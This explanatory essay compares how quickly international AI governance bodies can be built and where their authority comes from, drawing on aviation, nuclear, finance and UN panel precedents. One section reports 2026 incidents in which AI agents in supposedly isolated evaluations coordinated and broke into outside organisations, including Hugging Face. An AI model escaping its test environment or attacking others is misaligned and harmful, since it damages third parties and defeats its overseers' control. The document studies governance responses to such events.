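# Which institutions for AI can be built quickly, and where their authority would come from

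## What makes an institution quick to build, and what gives it authority?

AI governance means managing the effects of artificial intelligence through laws, agreements, technical standards and standing institutions. Much of it happens within individual countries, but AI models cross borders easily, and since 2023 governments, companies and researchers have proposed many international bodies to deal with the most capable systems. In spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for AI that would far surpass human abilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, and others looked to institutions in climate science and civil aviation as examples. Less than a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to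 Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded. By then, many people expected a set of overlapping bodies with no single authority above them, which political scientists call a regime complex.

Any institution for AI has to start work soon enough to matter, and it has to give states and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) a reason to cooperate with it. These demands can conflict, because the negotiation and ratification that give an institution a firm legal basis are slow.

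### Six forms and the work they might do

Most proposals take one of six forms:

- A scientific panel is a group of experts with a mandate to assess evidence but not to make rules, on the pattern of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).
- An existing international body, such as the International Telecommunication Union, can add AI to the work it already does.
- A new treaty organisation, such as an IAEA for AI, comes into being through an agreement that states sign and usually ratify, and it has its own legal personality.
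- A standards body can arise from a political declaration without any treaty, which makes it an informal intergovernmental body; the usual model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.
- A national agency answers to one government, as does AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models; agencies that cooperate regularly across borders form a government network.
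- An industry or multi-stakeholder body lets companies, researchers or civil society groups share decisions, with or without governments at the table.

The borders between these forms are blurred. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, also includes small secretariats that support a single treaty, such as the unit that serves the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a secretariat has a treaty behind it but a much narrower mandate than a full organisation.

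An institution's form is separate from its function. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) identified eight tasks before asking which bodies might perform them. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms, helping countries put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing chips. LawAI sorted forty-nine proposals into seven models, one of which, stabilisation and emergency response, is not among the eight tasks. Together, the two lists reduce to six functions: assessing evidence, setting rules, checking compliance, responding to emergencies, joint research and sharing benefits.

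Some of these functions need far more cooperation from outsiders than others. A panel that assesses evidence needs experts and data, but researchers who study digital technologies often face restrictions on data access that climate scientists do not. An inspector needs access to models, records and computing centres, whose owners can refuse. Ho and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found that several organisations, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7, were already working on consensus, and that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had started work on norms. They found little implementation support, oversight or certification.

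Ho and colleagues named obstacles for each of the four institutions they described. A commission of experts would have little research to draw on and would have to resist politicisation. An organisation that set and monitored standards would struggle to keep up with the technology and to persuade states to join. A partnership to spread access would distribute tools that have dangerous uses as well as good ones. A joint safety laboratory might not get access to the best models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

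Governments can also do these jobs without founding a new institution. They can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt the organisations they have. LawAI's review concentrates on new institutions, but it warned that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much world politics has changed since. States now tend to extend existing norms and bodies, and the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements in place of treaties. The Carnegie Endowment went further and judged that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress would have to start with declarations and norms. This is an informed forecast, but the record of how past institutions were founded is stronger evidence.

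### Five dates

Officials who promise to set up a body "quickly" may mean any of five dates: when someone proposes it, when the founding act is taken, when the first staff start work, when they first publish or decide something, or when a state or developer first visibly changes what it does. The founding act is the decision by governments or companies that creates the body, and it can be a treaty, a resolution, a summit declaration, a law or a contract. Announcements usually mark the founding act, but any benefit comes later, when a state or developer changes its conduct.

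Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition came out fourteen months later, in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. The report's first effect on conduct is much harder to date. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but the timing alone does not show that the report influenced any of them. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, so nobody can check whether governments followed its advice.

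The proposal for an IAEA for superintelligence had famous sponsors, but attention moved elsewhere before any government acted to establish it. Delays can also come after a law is passed. The European Parliament passed the European Union's AI Act in March 2024, but under that year's timetable most provisions would apply only two years after the law entered into force. Treaties involve a similar wait, because signing one is not enough to bring it into force. Normally, a set number of states must ratify it first.

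An existing organisation's speed on AI should be measured from the date someone proposes a new task for it, not from the year it was founded. The second date is when the decision is made to give it that task, which counts as its founding. The organisation may already have offices, staff and a budget but nobody who can evaluate an AI model, in which case the third date is the day those people arrive.

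### Where authority comes from

In *Who governs the globe?*, Avant, Finnemore and Sell (2010) ask who the "global governors" are. Their answer includes states, international organisations, corporations, professional associations and advocacy groups. They object to the way scholars of international relations often describe global governance as something that happens without anyone doing it. They define authority as the ability to induce deference in others, according to a reading note on the book (Desentis, 2019). To defer is to go along with a decision because of who made it, without necessarily liking it or agreeing with it. Authority in this sense exists only as long as other people recognise it, so a founding document alone cannot create it.

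Avant and her coauthors distinguish five sources of authority. Institutional authority comes from holding an office in an established structure, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does. Delegated authority comes from states, a legislature or a body's members, who lend it for a stated task. Expert authority comes from specialised knowledge and others' trust in it. Principled authority comes from being seen to stand for a moral cause, and capacity-based authority comes from visibly getting things done.

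A new AI body will gain some kinds of authority faster than others. A government can delegate a task to it in a single document. The body can also draw on existing authority by hiring people with expert reputations, and the IMF recruits economists from prestigious universities for much the same reason. But it can't hire anyone with a record of competence in a job that no one has done before, so a new inspectorate has to earn that record through its first cases.

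Different sources of authority can also conflict. Experts at the United Nations, for example, commonly complain that the institution's bureaucracy keeps their advice from having effect. In an interview with UC Irvine (2011), Avant said that governors depend on continued deference and so must act in ways that fit the basis of their authority. This helps explain why the IPCC presents its work as relevant to policy but never prescriptive. A scientific panel that began issuing orders would lose some of the trust it had gained as a neutral assessor. Success also carries a risk, because states may reward a competent body with tasks it lacks the means to perform.

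In a review of the book, Pinto (2013) raised the objection that expertise, principle and capacity are sources of influence, whereas authority includes a right to rule backed by coercive power, which only states hold. International law gives this objection some support. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, Christiano and Sciaraffa treat treaty-created bodies as the only ones that claim authority over states, and then only within the terms of the treaty. By that standard, a treaty organisation could have international authority but a panel of volunteers could not. *Four Conceptions of Authority in International Relations* (2021) reports that scholars increasingly agree that international authority exists, but not on what it is.

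The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor giving a diagnosis has the first kind, and a speed limit has the second. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. A scientific panel only needs people to believe its findings, but a standards body or an inspectorate needs others to follow its directions even when they would prefer not to. Pinto's objection is a serious one for these bodies, since a developer may follow an expert body's advice for years and then ignore it when it delays a profitable release.

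### Authority, leverage and legitimacy

People can comply for reasons that have little to do with authority, and an observer may not be able to tell the reasons apart. An employee whose manager asks for the reports in a certain order may think another order would be more efficient, but does as asked because arranging the work is the manager's job. The manager has authority, though it would not cover an instruction to do something dangerous. A farmer who repacks vegetables in the crates that a supermarket chain demands may think the chain has no business dictating crates, but does it because the chain buys most of the crop. The chain has leverage, meaning control over something others need, so that refusing would harm them. Legitimacy is the belief, or the justified claim, that a body has the right to do what it does. A resident who votes against a levy for a new roof but pays it because the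 vote was fair is responding to legitimacy.

Authority and legitimacy usually occur together, but either can exist without the other. Patients believe their doctor even though the doctor has no right to give them orders. Residents may all ignore rules that their fairly elected committee has every right to set.

The clearest example of leverage in AI is hardware. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale to China of certain AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls work whether or not anyone in China considers them legitimate. A body without a treaty or a long reputation could still have an effect if its members controlled a similar resource and set conditions on access to it.

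Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, offers a way to distinguish three motives for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. If actors obey out of fear, he expects heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. If they obey out of self-interest, compliance should last as long as they gain more than they lose by it. Only a belief that the rule is right gives them a reason to follow it at a loss. Hurd concedes that nobody can observe motives directly and that they are usually mixed. Still, his scheme suggests that if a company delays a product because of an institution's findings, with no penalty in prospect, that is good evidence of the institution's authority. A safety policy the company would have written anyway is very weak evidence, even if the institution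 requested it.

Realists in international relations doubt that such cases will be common among states. They think states care above all about their power relative to other states, which keeps cooperation shallow and fragile. It would be hard to prove them wrong with AI. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and they expected that pressure to grow as the technology advanced. A signature on a declaration is therefore weak evidence of authority, since signing requires almost nothing of a state.

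### What a delay costs

The case for building institutions quickly rests on how fast AI changes. One common measure is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

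Suppose the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, and a new body needs two years to start work. Task length would double six times in those two years, growing by a factor of 64. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Six doublings would raise that to 32 hours, or four working days, so the body's staff would face much more capable systems than the ones its founders had designed it for. In general, if *T* is the delay and *d* the doubling time, task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*.

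The result depends heavily on *d*. Bengio and colleagues also put the previous year's figure at under 10 minutes, so it at least tripled in a year. Tripling every year means doubling about every seven and a half months, close to METR's average of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay before work starts | Growth in task length if it doubles every four months | Growth if it triples every year |
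|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 9 times |
| 5 years | about 33,000 times | 243 times |

The bottom row is an extrapolation of a short trend, not a forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt that the trend will hold so far ahead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hardest to measure for the newest models. The tasks are also only a selection, and a longer task is not always a more dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems failing at some tasks that seem simple. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows for lack of data or energy, continues at its recent pace, or speeds up sharply because AI begins to accelerate AI research.

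Some forecasters expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of past predictions, at 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since AI would have to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates fit badly with task lengths that keep doubling every four months for years, though they are not estimates of a doubling time. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

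The slower rate weakens the case for haste but does not remove it, because a two-year delay still means a ninefold change. A three-month delay matters little at either rate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Starting early is less risky for a body that can easily revise its rules. It will need that ability anyway, because the same growth will make whatever it publishes outdated. Between the first and second editions of the International AI Safety Report, the programming tasks within reach of AI agents grew at least threefold in length.

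## How long have comparable institutions taken to build?

AI capabilities grow fast enough that a two-year delay matters, but judging whether two years is slow or quick for building an institution requires looking at earlier ones. Some international bodies were set up within about two months of the event that prompted them, while others took more than three years or never opened. The table lists ten cases from aviation, nuclear energy, trade, finance and security. The second column gives the date of the proposal or, where an event prompted the institution, the date of that event.

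| Precedent | Proposal or event | Founding act | In force or at work | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 (a provisional body from 1945) | Treaty organisation |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | 1946 | None | Never; talks had failed by 1948 | Treaty organisation |
| International Trade Organization | 1947 | Charter signed in 1948 | Never | Treaty organisation |
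| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 8 December 1953 | 26 October 1956 | By August 1957 | Treaty organisation |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | Treaty that gave the IAEA a new task |
| Financial Action Task Force | 1989 | 1989 | Same year | Informal intergovernmental body |
| Financial Stability Forum | 1999 | 1999 | Same year | Government network |
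| Proliferation Security Initiative | 2003 | 2003 | Same year | Informal intergovernmental body |
| Financial Stability Board | 2008 | 2009 | Same year | Informal body, rebuilt from the Forum |
| Ukraine Defence Contact Group | February 2022 | April 2022 | Same month | Informal intergovernmental body |

The columns stop at the start of work because first publications and first effects are hard to compare. For example, a duty to report nuclear accidents has no effect that outsiders can see until an accident happens. The true failure rate is almost certainly higher than the list's two in ten, because scholars mostly study institutions that exist, and proposals abandoned inside a ministry leave few records.

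The International Trade Organization, the less familiar of those two failures, had a charter that governments negotiated in Havana but too few ratified. World trade ran instead on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a set of negotiated rules with no secretariat of its own. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, point out that the agreement borrowed the secretariat planned for the failed organisation and carried on that way for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

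### Civil aviation, 1944 to 1947

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 nations met in Chicago to write rules for international flight. The war had produced long-range aircraft, radar and many new airfields, but the law still consisted of scattered prewar agreements. The newsletter Regroup Playbook recounts that the United States, which led the world in aircraft production, wanted open skies, while Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

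The delegates never really settled the dispute over landing rights and market access, which they left to bilateral deals. Meanwhile, their subcommittees agreed on shared standards for weather reporting, air traffic control and pilots' licences. "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather," the US delegate Fiorello La Guardia joked to reporters. The conference lasted about five weeks, and states signed the Chicago Convention in December.

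Ratification took much longer. The Convention needed 26 ratifications, and ICAO formally came into existence in April 1947, 28 months after the signing. A provisional organisation had worked in Montreal since 1945 under an interim agreement, so the delay did less harm than it might have. ICAO's standards now fill 19 technical annexes, which national regulators put into effect and enforce.

Regroup Playbook recommends the same split for AI, with a multilateral body handling safety rules and smaller groups handling disputes over export controls or access to computing power. But safety and commerce may be harder to separate in AI, because a safety test that delays a model's release can put its developer at a serious competitive disadvantage, while an accurate weather report doesn't hurt an airline against its rivals.

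### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA, 1946 to 1957

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, nations would surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several discuss this episode. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which influential people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

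*The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) dates the first efforts at international control to 1946–1948 and records that they failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that a rival will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

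President Eisenhower proposed much less in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. His agency would spread peaceful uses of atomic energy and guard against the diversion of material to weapons, but states would keep their own programmes. The US State Department's declassified *History of IAEA Negotiations* treats the speech as the agency's origin, then covers bilateral talks with the Soviet Union before the multilateral ones. The General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1954, and a working group in Washington adopted a draft statute in April 1956.

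That autumn, 82 states met for over a month at a conference, according to *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, and 70 of them signed the Statute on 26 October. *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) argues that the most significant thing about the negotiations was that they succeeded at all, because this meant the United States and the Soviet Union had reached some agreement on atomic energy.

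The founders started planning before ratification. On the day of the signing they created a commission of 18 states, including both superpowers, to prepare the agency's staff, budget and programme. Three days later it had a technical working group. The IAEA Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) recommended a modest programme for the first year. The agency would help members plan research, find experts and use radioisotopes, and would study methods for the safeguards meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. The commission expected the agency to depend on its more advanced members for trained people and fissionable material. It also warned that knowledge was growing too quickly for anyone to foresee the opportunities.

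Ratifications followed the next summer. The UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958) records that Britain deposited its ratification on 29 July 1957, and the United States registered the Statute with the United Nations on 27 August. The whole process took about three years and eight months. Ratification took no more than ten months of that, and bargaining took almost all the rest. By contrast, ICAO took a few weeks of bargaining and then more than two years of waiting for signatories to ratify. Founding an AI treaty organisation quickly therefore requires shortening both stages.

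### Chernobyl and the early notification convention, 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and Swedish monitors picked up the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. Governments responded with a treaty that requires states to warn each other about nuclear accidents. We can follow how the treaty was made almost week by week in the IAEA's documents.

The IAEA's Board of Governors decided on 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, to have government experts draft the text. The agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) reports that experts from 62 member states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The United States, the Soviet Union, Iran, Iraq and Israel all sent delegations. The experts adopted the text by consensus, along with a companion convention on assistance after an accident.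 The Board commended both to member states on 22 September, and a special session of the General Conference adopted them between 24 and 26 September.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent by signature alone if its own law allowed. Three did so on the first day, and the convention entered into force thirty days later, on 27 October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion.

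The low threshold helped, as did the agency's existing board, building and legal staff. The convention's content mattered at least as much. A state must report an accident "forthwith" if it has caused, or may cause, a release of radiation that crosses a border and could affect another state's safety. The report must cover the time, place and nature of the accident, its assumed cause, the likely spread of the radiation and any protective measures. The IAEA passes the information on and keeps a contact point open around the clock.

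The Early Notification Convention places little burden on a government unless it has an accident. It gives the International Atomic Energy Agency no power to send inspectors to check a state's account. States "may" notify others of accidents outside the scope of the duty, but need not. When they join, they can also opt out of binding arbitration and of the International Court of Justice. Even so, the experts who drafted the convention discussed several proposals for a different scope, and some recorded reservations about the final text. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, including international organisations such as the World Health Organization.

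Some AI proposals resemble this convention much more closely than they resemble the IAEA. A duty to report serious AI incidents would need contact points, a form, someone to pass on the messages, and a definition of an incident. That definition may be harder to write for AI, since no instrument measures a dangerous model's escape the way a monitoring station measures radiation.

### Why informal bodies cost less

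Five of the ten precedents in the table have no treaty behind them, and all five started within about a year. Abbott and Faude (2020) offer a theory of why in *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*. They group informal intergovernmental bodies, government networks and public–private partnerships as "low-cost institutions", which on average cost substantially less than treaty-based institutions to create, run, change and leave. These institutions also have lower sovereignty costs, meaning that members give up less control over their own decisions.

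Political declarations are quicker to conclude than treaties for two reasons. A government negotiating a treaty has reason to fight over every clause, because a bad one may bind it for decades. After signing, it must often get the treaty through a legislature, where opponents have a second chance to stop it. Ministers or officials can agree to a political declaration among themselves, and a government that regrets joining can stop taking part.

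Vabulas and Snidal listed 29 informal organisations, each with between four and 131 members, that hold regular meetings but have no independent secretariat. They expect states to choose this form when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weak enforcement, or when they are very unsure what other states want. If a government breaks an informal promise, other governments may still trust it less the next time it negotiates.

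Counts of institutions fit the theory. *Low-Cost Institutions*, by Abbott and Faude in E-International Relations, reports that informal intergovernmental organisations grew from 27 to 72 over three decades, and government networks from 25 to 141. Governments deposited about 35 multilateral treaties with the United Nations in each decade between 1950 and 2000, but 20 in the following decade and none between 2011 and 2013. Cost is probably not the only cause. A chapter on the *supply of informal international governance* argues that new communication technologies made informal cooperation more feasible and cheaper to run. Officials also benefit, because a body made up of officials gives them influence they would otherwise share with legislators.

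Members of these bodies still make decisions together. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, distinguish collective decision-making from delegation. Informal organisations can have the first without the second. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on standards, works this way. Its conclusions have no legal force, and the committee relies on national authorities to write them into their own rules.

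Governments give up binding rules and strong enforcement in return for speed. The Proliferation Security Initiative, through which states cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, began in 2003 without any change to the law of the sea, so its members gained no authority to stop such shipments on the high seas. Abbott and Faude consider treaty-based institutions the better choice where states disagree sharply about who gains, have strong reasons to cheat and can easily hide it. A limit on training powerful AI models would meet all three conditions. An informal body could probably handle an exchange of testing methods well, since few of these conditions would apply.

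Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, is more sceptical and suspects that many informal bodies are poorly suited to the problems they face. If governments choose the form because it suits them politically, its popularity is weak evidence that it works. Abbott and Faude partly agree, accepting that states sometimes choose an institution that demands little of them in order to signal action without taking a harder step. The short founding times in the table are therefore evidence of how quickly a body can start, but not of whether it achieves anything.

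### What explains the fast cases?

The most common explanation for why some institutions are built quickly is a crisis. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires one, and points to the world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations. Several rows of the table support this argument. The explosion at Chernobyl led to a treaty within five months, and after the financial crisis of 2008 the G20 governments quickly rebuilt the Financial Stability Forum as the Financial Stability Board. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its veto paralysed the UN Security Council. By April, supporters of Ukraine had formed a contact group to coordinate military aid, as Biedermann and Stephen recount in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*.

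The nuclear cases fit less well with the idea that crises produce institutions. Few events have shocked governments as much as the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, yet the Baruch Plan failed. Chesterman traces the IAEA to the same bombings, but the agency opened twelve years later, and if gaps that long are allowed, almost any institution can be traced to a crisis. He also names climate change as a crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus and too little action. Histories of institutions rarely include crises that produced none, so the link between crises and new institutions looks stronger than it is.

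The number of founders doesn't explain much either. Sixty-two states sent experts to draft the notification convention, and more than fifty went to Chicago. The Ukraine group has 57 member states and the European Union. The Baruch Plan failed mainly because two governments disagreed. The outcome seems to depend on whether the states that could wreck the project agree. In the IAEA's case, the Americans spent much of the time before 1956 finding out whether the Soviet Union would. A conference of a hundred countries on AI might move quickly if the United States and China had already settled the main points, and a meeting of those two alone might still fail.

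Institutions founded without a treaty have a better record. Every informal body in the table began work in the year of its founding, and both complete failures were treaty organisations. But the notification convention was also a treaty, and it bound its first members sooner than most treaty organisations in the table could hire staff. Its drafters avoided the usual delay by requiring only three ratifications, while the Chicago Convention required 26. A treaty with such a low threshold binds very few states at first, which is acceptable for a warning system because each new member makes it more useful. It would be much less acceptable for a limit on AI development, because early members would hold back while their competitors did not.

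A narrow technical task helped states agree quickly in Chicago, and again in Vienna on the 1986 notification convention. The Ukraine group doesn't fit this pattern, because arming a country at war is neither narrow nor merely technical. But its members keep control of their own weapons and budgets and decide what to give, just as the notification convention left every reactor under national control. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have put atomic energy, the most powerful technology of its time, under international control.

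The best single explanation for how quickly these institutions were built is therefore how little the indispensable states had to give up. They usually give up less when the task is narrow or there is no treaty. A crisis mainly affects the timing. It can bring ministers together within weeks, but what they accept still depends on what they would have to give up. Ten cases that were not chosen at random cannot prove this, but they suggest that after a serious AI incident, governments would probably be quick to create channels, dialogues and voluntary commitments, and slow to create anything that could overrule them.

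### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of outside organisations during safety and security evaluations. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) covers the largest case, an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, the testing organisation, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

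Another developer, Anthropic, had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

By 7 October, 83 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, governments had taken these new steps:

- On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Axios (September 2026) covered the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.
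- On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press (September 2026) described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
- On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (October 2026) in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

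The United Nations produced many proposals but no new body in those weeks. Regroup Playbook reports that almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at September's General Assembly raised AI. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Singapore proposed a framework convention. Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries joined a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for AI to remain under human control. It urged governments to build on existing mechanisms while they explored whether AI needs a new institution. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance were legally established before the summer, so the incidents cannot have led to their creation.

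This matches the prediction fairly well. The American steps came quickly, 71 to 80 days after the disclosure, and each needed only a decision by leaders or a signature from companies. It is less certain that the incidents caused these steps, because the two presidents had trade and military matters to discuss anyway and worry about AI and cybersecurity was already growing. Chesterman notes that the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had raised such concerns by the middle of the year.

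It would be unfair to expect a finished treaty by October. At the same point after Chernobyl, in mid-July 1986, the experts had not yet met in Vienna, and on the same timetable as their convention, an AI convention would be adopted on 16 December 2026. But the IAEA's governors had ordered a draft within 25 days of the explosion. The calls for an AI convention at the General Assembly were still proposals from individual governments, and none of the three American steps gave anyone the job of drafting a binding text.

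## What can a scientific panel do, and how fast?

Scientists responded to the agent incidents of 2026 faster than diplomats did. On 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, a United Nations panel of 40 experts published a brief about it. The United States announced its incident channel with China four days later. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that all three occurred together outside a laboratory that summer, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

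The panel could publish quickly because it didn't need any government's approval or ask any government to give anything up. But a government that dislikes the brief can also ignore it without consequence. A panel has some control over whether people believe its findings, but almost no control over whether they act on them.

### Three panels and their rules

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Its member governments elect a bureau of scientists, which picks authors from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. The authors, who are unpaid, control the long chapters of each report but have less control over the short summary for policymakers, which is the part most ministers read. Government delegates approve that summary line by line, by consensus, with authors in the room. Delegates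 can soften or cut a sentence, but they can't make it contradict the chapters.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023, has a much simpler structure. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, but Bengio and colleagues state that these advisers gave only technical feedback and that the writers had full discretion over the content. Of the fourteen people in its secretariat, nine work at AISI and five at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

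The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI falls between the two. Governments appoint its members, as the table shows, but have no say over the text.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau that governments elect | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
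| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Can governments change it? | Yes, in the summary | No, they can only comment | No |
| Secretariat | Geneva, at the World Meteorological Organization | AISI and Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Money | Mainly voluntary contributions from governments | Staff from the two host institutes | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |
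| Proposal | 1987 | November 2023 | 2024 |
| Founding act | 1988 | November 2023 | 26 August 2025 |
| Start of work | November 1988 | By early 2024 | March 2026 |
| First publication | August 1990 | May 2024 (interim) | 1 July 2026 (preliminary) |
| First visible effect | December 1990, when climate treaty talks began | Unclear | Unclear |

The Safety Report was the quickest because one host government could supply the staff and start at once. Its interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out six months after the Bletchley summit. The IPCC took 21 months to get from its first session to its first report. Each full assessment cycle now takes it five years or more, which would be far too slow for AI.

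Even an annual report goes out of date quickly. At the growth rates the UN panel cites, the tasks that AI systems can complete become three to eight times longer in a year. Both AI panels therefore need a way to publish between editions. The UN panel's founding resolution allows it to issue briefs on single topics whenever it considers them necessary.

### The UN panel, from resolution to report

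Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation from Secretary-General Guterres's advisory body on AI. Governments accepted the idea in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. They then spent several months negotiating the terms in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

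The result was resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August. It provides for a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or employer. Each year the panel must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

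More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated after an open call for members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and Guterres recommended 40 of them. This time the United States asked for a vote. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

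The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything or even recommend regulation, so her objection is inaccurate as a description of the panel, but it makes more sense as a worry about what comes afterwards. The panel presents its annual report to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in its resolution the General Assembly asks the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance.

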